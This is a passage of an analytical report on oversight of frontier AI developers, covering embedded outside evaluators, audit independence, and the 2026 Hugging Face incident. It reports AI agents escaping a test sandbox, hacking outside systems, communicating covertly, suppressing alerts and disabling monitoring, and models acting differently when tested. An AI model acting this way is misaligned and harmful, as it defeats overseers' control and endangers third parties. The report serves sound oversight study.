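Four older cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially because INPO meets all five. They do show that neither measurable results nor a powerful regulator is enough alone. Chemical companies' emissions could be measured, but nobody acted on the measurements, and Boeing's regulator did not get the information it needed.

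The conditions also depend on one another. Suppose six companies agree to split the cost of any accident equally, and one of them can spend $2 million on a measure that makes a $600 million accident one percentage point less likely. The measure saves $6 million on average. A company that bore the whole loss would buy the measure, but under the agreement the company's own share of the savings is only $1 million, so it would not. The other five save $5 million between them, which gives them a good reason to inspect the company and insist on the measure. Sharing losses could therefore make an industry safer if its members inspect one another, but less safe if nobody inspects.

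### What AI companies have and lack

Frontier AI involves few companies, an advantage the table leaves out. There are fewer frontier developers than the 22 members of INPO, and a small group can more easily notice when a member breaks the rules and prevent free riding. The developers also have an organisation to build on. According to Lawfare, every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

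Measuring outcomes is harder. Nuclear operators can count emergency shutdowns, which happen often enough to compare plants and usually harm nobody. AI companies could count similar warning signs, such as when a model entered a system without permission or worked unmonitored. But the companies have not agreed on definitions, and one with better monitoring would find more incidents and look worse. King and Lenox worried that chemical companies that reported their emissions carefully would look worse for the same reason.

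Inspection has barely begun. The signers of the White House Accord are supposed to hire auditors by the end of December, and METR has spent a few weeks inside some companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a Google proposal for something closer to regular inspection. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. As with Responsible Care, no AI industry body punishes members for breaking their promises, and California's fines are too small to deter an expensive breach.

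OpenAI's accident in July damaged trust in the whole industry, so AI companies share some losses. But no law makes Anthropic or Google help pay for damage that an OpenAI model causes. Until one does, or an insurer ties each company's premiums to the conduct of all of them, AI companies have much less reason than nuclear operators to spend money on checking one another.

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June and put similar pressure on OpenAI. Lawfare reports that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. American AI companies therefore face occasional threats but very little routine surveillance, which is nearly the opposite of what helped under the Clean Air Act. The European AI Office has the legal powers to conduct routine surveillance but doesn't yet have enough staff to use them widely.

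Even if AI companies met all five conditions, they could not simply copy INPO. Its inspectors visit a limited number of fixed sites that use a few well-understood designs. Frontier developers release major models every few months and may change internal ones every day, so an inspection every two years would miss most of what they do.

Safety is also less likely to be profitable in AI. An unexpected reactor shutdown immediately costs the operator money, whereas an AI model that evades its monitoring may keep earning money for its developer, and fixing the problem may delay the next release. Hausman's finding that competition was associated with safer reactors is therefore weak evidence that competition will make AI safer.

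Peer inspection may be the hardest part of INPO's model for AI developers to copy. When INPO began, most nuclear operators were regulated utilities that did not compete for customers, so they could lend engineers to one another without losing business. The Deepwater Horizon commission doubted that oil companies would do this as readily, because their technology varies more and they want to keep it from competitors. AI developers guard their methods at least as closely, and antitrust law limits what they can agree on, so they would probably have to rely on outside assessors. Those assessors might depend on the developers for access and fees, much as pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat depended on the factories they checked.

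## Can assessors admitted by the company be independent?

A developer that admits outside assessors decides who comes in, what they see and often what they may publish. It can also choose not to invite them back, which gives the assessors a reason to go easy on the company even if nobody asks them to. Factories in Gujarat had similar power over their pollution auditors until a group of economists and the state's regulator tried taking that power away from some of the factories.

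### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. Normally each plant chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants emitted too much particulate matter (dust and soot), while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

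The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not pick a lenient auditor or withhold payment from a strict one. Technicians also returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors could earn a bonus for accurate readings.

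Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's emissions were within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. An honest report put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator could order a plant to close.

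The experiment cannot show which change helped most. Random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements all began together, and any of them might have failed alone. For instance, an auditor whose work nobody rechecks could still take a bribe from a randomly assigned plant. The bonus came a year later, which gives some clue to its effect, but by then auditors and plants had had a year to adjust to the other changes. The results therefore support the whole package but provide little evidence about how one part would work alone at an AI company.

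### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman each promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Tense negotiations followed. On 5 October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what assessors could publish, even though Amodei had said that assessors should publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that assessors would carry trade secrets to rivals, and they discussed having employees watch the assessors at work and barring assessors from working inside two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

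Anthropic's terms had become more generous by 15 October, when it announced its agreement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of one of these agreements.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert human control, for agreed models and periods |
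| Size and duration | Six people, with "ongoing" access promised by Amodei | Six people for four months |
| Access to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Only employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Internal systems and messages | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Selected code, data and monitoring systems, but no access to Slack, the staff messaging service |
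| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Publication | METR decides, and can publicly dispute redactions | Two reports, in which Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Payment | METR takes no fee but receives free use of models | Apollo normally charges a market rate |

METR's team still cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because assessors may also work for other companies, but generally aims to share it when the stakes are high enough. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material. In return, METR can publish whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long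 as it does not reveal the redacted text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Only METR has these terms, which are the top tier of three described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Assessors in the middle tier have less access but can publish without approval. In the bottom tier, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review of the company's work on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review. New assessors may need time to learn how a company's systems work, but under this arrangement they depend most on Anthropic's approval while they are hoping to move up a tier.

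UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide evidence merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having one person's mistake presented as fact, but it also means that an engineer's warning may never appear in the report. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

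OpenAI's other three agreements differ considerably:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Within that run, it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. OpenAI and METR have also agreed provisionally on a test of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a research lab that studies and tests AI systems, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after training. It can use only the models and safety documents that OpenAI approves, and speak only to approved researchers.
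- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Goodfire's work is hard to describe as oversight. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work but thinks it looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

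### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

The new assessors mostly cannot message OpenAI staff, read discussions of a problem or follow a lead to another team, as an OpenAI employee who studies alignment can. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

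Assessors who want a substantive conversation with someone outside the approved list must first involve OpenAI's management, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws on NPR reporting. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argued that unrestricted interviews help assessors find their blind spots. An assessor who does not know a problem exists will not know whom to ask about it. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, complained that the programme treats auditors like contractors hired for particular tasks.

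OpenAI replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a way to get informal findings confirmed.

The lack of industry standards is a weak excuse, because Altman set one when he promised the access that an employee has. Anthropic had also come much closer to that level of access a month earlier. The stronger defence is that these are pilots. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly satisfy the White House Accord, which is much less demanding, and gives OpenAI credit for inviting capable assessors without being forced to. But he considers the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge unless OpenAI uses them as a step towards fuller access.

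### What the assessors asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published its own terms in September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including staff of METR and Transluce who signed in a personal capacity. It sets five conditions:

1. Assessors should be meaningfully independent and control what they write. The developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on their findings.
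2. Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report their disagreements.
3. Assessors should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak freely to the company's board, and the company should be able to redact only for a limited time and for narrow reasons.
4. Assessors should have protection from retaliation, including funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
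5. Assessors should have the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's agreement with METR does well on independence and comes close on access, but Anthropic withholds the model's architecture, which the Forum's exceptions don't cover. SecureBio's terms fall short on control of publication. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is in some tension with the condition on independence. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, but since December 2025 Accenture has also had a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers, so a damaging report could hurt Accenture's own sales.

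OpenAI does better on variety, because it admitted four organisations with different specialities at once. It falls well short on access, and its control over employees' statements is hard to reconcile with the Forum's view of transparency. Neither company has solved the problem of retaliation. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A company can punish an assessor by letting its access lapse, without suing it or stopping its pay.

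Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot remove its examiners.

Apollo Research accepted weaker terms than its own principles call for. On 29 September it published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which argues for giving evaluators the same access as an employee. Apollo thinks that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. It adds that models may behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.

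Seven weeks later, Apollo agreed to work with approved employees and selected models. The pilot lets Apollo study training and internal use, which is an improvement on testing finished models. Apollo called it an ambitious first step towards broader rights. If Apollo had refused, it would have upheld the principle but had even less to examine, and OpenAI could probably have found a less demanding assessor.

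### True statements about a narrow question

An assessor can write nothing false and still mislead readers if the company chooses what the assessor examines. Suppose a developer uses 20 models internally and five of them sometimes evade monitoring. An assessor has time to study three. If the assessor chooses them at random, the chance that all three are clean is

15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 ≈ 40%

so the assessor has a 60% chance of finding a problem. If the developer chooses, and knows which models misbehave, the chance can fall to zero. The assessor could then truthfully report that three models had shown no sign of evasion. Many readers would take this as good news about the other 17.

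The OpenAI agreements leave room for this mistake. Apollo will test, among other claims, whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, but only for the models and periods in the agreement. METR's alignment assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is a sensible place to start because OpenAI's most capable models may come from it. A clean result would still reveal little about smaller runs, where engineers might take more risks.

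Good reporting reduces the danger. OpenAI itself recommends that reports specify which claim an evaluation was meant to test, and Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess. METR had similar rights when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, in work separate from the new embedded team. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discloses in a note at the top that Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

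These disclosures help people who read the whole report, but they do much less for an investor or official who hears only that independent experts have assessed the company. Letting the assessor choose the sample would help both groups without requiring the company to reveal more to the public. METR will be able to choose the sample within one training run at OpenAI, but the two organizations agreed on that run in advance.

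### Who pays the assessors?

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. In August it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give METR access and tokens, the units they use to measure and sell the use of their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for assessments. If a company stopped providing them, METR's work would be harder, though its income would not be cut off.

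Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies Apollo expects to assess. Staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its assessment. These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular finding, but Apollo may still want the developer to hire it again.

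Accenture is in a similar position, on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better.

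Donations can also create conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that billionaires, their foundations and a "revolving door" of staff tie the Forum's members closely to the AI industry. Many of these organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they will do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. A donor who owns part of an AI company could lose money if an assessor damages it. Donations could also create the opposite bias, because a donor who fears a catastrophe may be more willing to fund alarming results.

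People also move between these organisations. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for a charitable funder of AI safety. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the independence rules for financial auditors.

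The Forum has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, for managing such conflicts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists several gaps in it. AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires assessors to disclose when a competitor owns part of them but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

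The Forum could close most of these gaps by rewriting the standard. It could, for example, make assessors disclose job offers and wait a year before joining a company they had assessed. A ban on anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. Bak-Coleman's remaining objection, that an assessor may soften a report to keep its access, is harder to meet because disclosure would not remove that temptation.

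There are also few assessors. Gyges thinks METR is too small to check Anthropic, and six people cannot follow everything that happens at a company whose models change daily. METR and Redwood Research had only six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

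### Would the Gujarat design work for AI?

Pooled funding would be the easiest part of the design to copy. If five developers each paid $10 million a year into a common fund, it would have $50 million a year to spend on assessments. Anthropic's contribution would be about 0.2% of its 2025 revenue. The fund would help assessors such as Apollo and Accenture, which could then criticise a developer without risking a fee. It would do little for METR, which already takes no fees but still needs the company's permission for access.

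Random assignment would deal with access more directly. Suppose there are four qualified assessors, one much stricter than the others, and each developer draws one at random every year. A developer has a 25% chance of drawing the strict one in any year and a 76% chance of drawing it at least once in five years. The strict assessor has no reason to soften its report, because what it writes doesn't affect future draws. But if a developer can veto even one name, it can always keep the strict assessor out.

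With so few assessors, a draw would often produce a bad match. The Forum's twelve members have different skills, and a group that studies biological weapons could not simply take over METR's work on monitoring. A fair draw would therefore have to take place within each speciality, where there may be only two or three candidates. If developers also stopped an organisation from working at two companies at once, five developers would need five qualified organisations for each kind of assessment. Separate teams, like METR's at Anthropic, could avoid this, because one organisation can serve several developers if its teams do not share confidential material.

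Annual draws would also waste knowledge. An embedded assessor may spend months learning how a company trains and monitors its models, and a replacement would have to start again. To reduce this loss, a developer could admit an assessor for a longer term, such as three years, with no right to end the arrangement early except for a serious breach of confidentiality. The assessor would then be free to criticise the company for most of that time, although the prospect of renewal might make the assessor more cautious towards the end. A rule against renewal would remove that pressure, but it would require enough assessors to take over.

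Repeat checks are harder in AI than in a factory. The technicians in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the two readings. A second AI assessor could rerun a test or draw a new sample of logs, but would find it harder to check the first assessor's judgment that a company's overall risk was low. A bonus for accuracy has the same problem, because nobody knows the correct answer. One substitute would be to plant a few known faults in a monitoring system and pay assessors according to how many they found. But someone at the company would have to plant the faults and keep them secret, and assessors who are good at finding planted faults might not be as good at finding real ones.

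The shortage of assessors is therefore a reason to start with pooled fees and long fixed terms, and to add random assignment as the field grows. But an AI developer could refuse any of these arrangements or later leave the fund, whereas the plants in Gujarat were legally required to accept an audit, and the regulator supported the experiment. A government could require developers to take part, as California would if it adopted its expert panel's suggestion that officials assign the auditors.

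## Do companies detect and disclose their own failures?

Most of a developer's failures will happen when no outside assessor is watching, even if it gives assessors generous access. Outsiders then learn of a failure only if the company notices it and tells someone. Every approach to governance with little outside access depends on both steps. A board can't respond to an incident that the safety team missed, auditors sample logs that the company's own software produced, and a legal deadline for reporting incidents doesn't help if nobody has noticed the incident.

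Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company notices half of its serious failures and discloses 60% of those. Outsiders then learn of 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of these failures. If the company disclosed every failure it noticed, the share would rise only to 50%. Heavier penalties can make things worse, because a company that expects to be punished for whatever it finds has a reason not to look very hard.

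### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on the models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* supplies most of the dates below.

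| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training gain internet access that OpenAI did not intend | Around this time, an internal team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | An alert flags unusual activity during a hacking test | On-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to an internal system that agents have taken over | Staff take the system offline, but the leaders in charge of incident response do not realise how much the agents are communicating |
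| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the attack early the next week and contains it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public knows about the attack but not whose agents carried it out |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data | OpenAI does not know that its own agents were responsible |
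| 19 July | An alert flags agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigates but sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company | Both companies see that they are probably investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the activity behind the 19 July alert, but that was agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI's report treats as separate from the events that led to the break-in. Without those attacks, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn about the agents involved in the break-in. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of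 OpenAI attack* relays a claim by Reuters' sources that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was over, which is consistent with OpenAI's own dates.

OpenAI took nine days after the first break-in to connect its agents to the attack, then told the public one day later. It had missed better chances earlier. Its agents had reached the internet without permission 55 days before OpenAI made the connection.

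Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's statement of 21 July names the companies and, in later updates, the outside advisers it was working with, but does not mention a report to any government agency. OpenAI may not have been required to report the attack to California, since nobody was injured.

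### What later reviews added

OpenAI's first statement did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July. On 5 August, according to Fortune (2026), its executives said the company had discovered and shut down messages between agents in early July, but the agents then found another way to communicate. The technical report later described the whole sequence and conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

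Much of the evidence was already in OpenAI's records. After the attack, its researchers examined millions of records of its models' reasoning and actions. They found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model. They also ran records of the attack through a review system that OpenAI recommends to its customers. In early experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

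OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. It could probably have used the review system to raise an alarm without blocking anything, and still have got its measurement. OpenAI therefore failed to notice at least partly because of where it chose to look, and less because of the limits of the technology.

On 28 July, OpenAI reported that agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it had found nothing else as severe. Around the end of September, it said it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its systems. OpenAI cautioned that a notice does not necessarily mean that agents saw private information or compromised a system, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling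 Of Sensitive Information*.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and sued it on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and then obstructed the state's attempt to find out how often this had happened.

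According to the state's complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count does not measure how serious the incidents were, but the complaint describes some as attacks similar to the one on Hugging Face, including attacks on foreign government databases of health information. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, even an official with subpoena power has struggled to get evidence from the company.

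California calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and its assurances about safe testing deceptive. It wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state still has to prove these allegations, which it made on "information and belief".

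OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack, that its controls needed strengthening and that it could have responded sooner. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* notes that the company has called the attack a "warning shot". But OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had been transparent and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. His reply, as the Associated Press quotes it, does not address the figure of 80.

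The two sides also describe the discovery differently. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's report says its staff found the link through their own investigation and then contacted Hugging Face. This matters for the lawsuit because the state is trying to show that OpenAI's monitoring did not work. But even in OpenAI's version, the monitoring raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests were running again by 7 July.

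### Failures without a victim

Hugging Face could raise the alarm because it was under attack, but other failures may go unnoticed for much longer. The gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors' chats lasted about eleven months before the company noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, points out that Anthropic then had to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who had used the earlier assessment had therefore relied on a mistake that Anthropic itself had not noticed.

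Misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, could be harder still to find, since a capable model might hide it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment is low. Its argument has three main parts:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- It is very unlikely that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not found.
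- If a model is misaligned anyway, Anthropic's safeguards have a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

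Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. A model that could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried poses little risk, whatever its goals. This reason gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own argument that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

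Jurkovic and colleagues found the rest of the case much less convincing. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore have overestimated how likely Anthropic was to notice a problem.

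METR had access to much more information when it reviewed a different part of the same report, on the risk from automated research. In November it again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. With better access, METR could question whether Anthropic had recognised this.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside testers from METR and Redwood Research also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and had not verified the company's fixes when they published a summary in October. The problem probably extends beyond these two companies. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on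 other AI systems, or on written instructions to the models, to keep models under control during tests.

### When staff talk to outsiders

Employees can tell outsiders about problems that managers have missed or would prefer to keep quiet. Whistleblower laws protect some employees when they report a danger or a crime. But an assessor also needs ordinary conversations with employees, such as an engineer explaining why a log looks strange. These may be riskier for the engineer because nobody has defined what is allowed.

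On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety team, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). All three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, Korbak as the contact for METR.

The researchers give a different account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak says OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an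 accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that also denied they were the source of a press report about security concerns over the company's latest model.

OpenAI replied the next day. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces its statement, in which the company said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

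Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right, and both accounts may be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an assessor. But the effect on other staff does not depend on what happened. Wang warned that colleagues would conclude they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups "without being told why". An engineer who does not know which conversation got Korbak dismissed may avoid all such conversations. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing individual cases by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell assessors.

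Some employees voice safety concerns publicly only when they leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major models, resigned in late September. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes an essay in which Robinson argues that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that the problem is their culture as much as their rules. Readers of OpenAI's safety reports would have benefited from knowing this earlier. When a warning comes with a resignation, the company also loses someone who took the risks seriously, and outsiders lose a source inside it.

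### How aviation collects its mistakes

Airlines also used to keep warnings to themselves. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots.

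Since 1976, the United States has had a confidential system for reporting aviation mistakes and hazards. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, alerts those who can fix the hazard and adds the report to a public database. The FAA, which can punish them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. People who cause accidents or commit crimes are not protected.

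Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had created a framework to identify when agents act against its instructions or goals. The company has also notified the affected organisations directly, which aviation's confidential reporting system is not designed to do. But OpenAI itself looks for incidents, decides which ones count and chooses whom to tell. An engineer who disagreed with the company about the alert of 27 June would still have had no neutral body to report to.

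A NASA-style system for AI would need some changes. There are so few frontier developers that a report could reveal which company it came from even with names removed. Some reports would also describe weaknesses that hackers could use, so the body running the system would have to share them privately with other developers. The FAA can promise pilots leniency because it is the agency that would punish them, but an AI engineer mostly has to fear punishment from an employer. A government could make it illegal to fire engineers for reporting, but it would be hard to prove why a company had dismissed someone.

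The system would also depend on people noticing their mistakes. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it, but an AI incident can go unnoticed for months. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a test. Anthropic did not identify the incident until August, so nobody could have reported it before then, even if they felt safe doing so.

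### Are companies getting better at reporting?

Companies arguably do detect and disclose their own failures. OpenAI named itself within a day of making the connection, and Anthropic announced three incidents of its own nine days later. Anthropic's August risk report also discloses several embarrassing failures. Mowshowitz's list of them includes agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources, and a training run for a production model that directly trained it on misaligned behaviour.

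There is also a strong case that outsiders forced these disclosures. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and could have identified OpenAI's agents itself, since its investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Security researchers and executives then pressed OpenAI to publish more, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic found its fourth incident only while it was collecting records to show METR. California learned of the more than 80 losses of control during an investigation.

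The disclosure on 21 July fits both explanations, because OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret for long. A better test is whether companies disclose failures that no outsider would have discovered. In early July, agents took over one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about the flaw the agents had used, but did not tell the public until after the attack. But in early October, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Anthropic's August disclosures also concerned failures that outsiders would have struggled to find.

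This suggests that disclosure has improved, though probably because officials, assessors and journalists were paying unusual attention when both companies made these admissions. The companies may disclose less when that attention fades. Outsiders also cannot compare the failures the companies disclosed with those they withheld.

Companies can also disclose an incident but play it down. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that its models had misaligned goals. It later walked this back, and Amodei has accepted that the letter could have been handled better, according to Mowshowitz.

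#### Why counting incidents does not help

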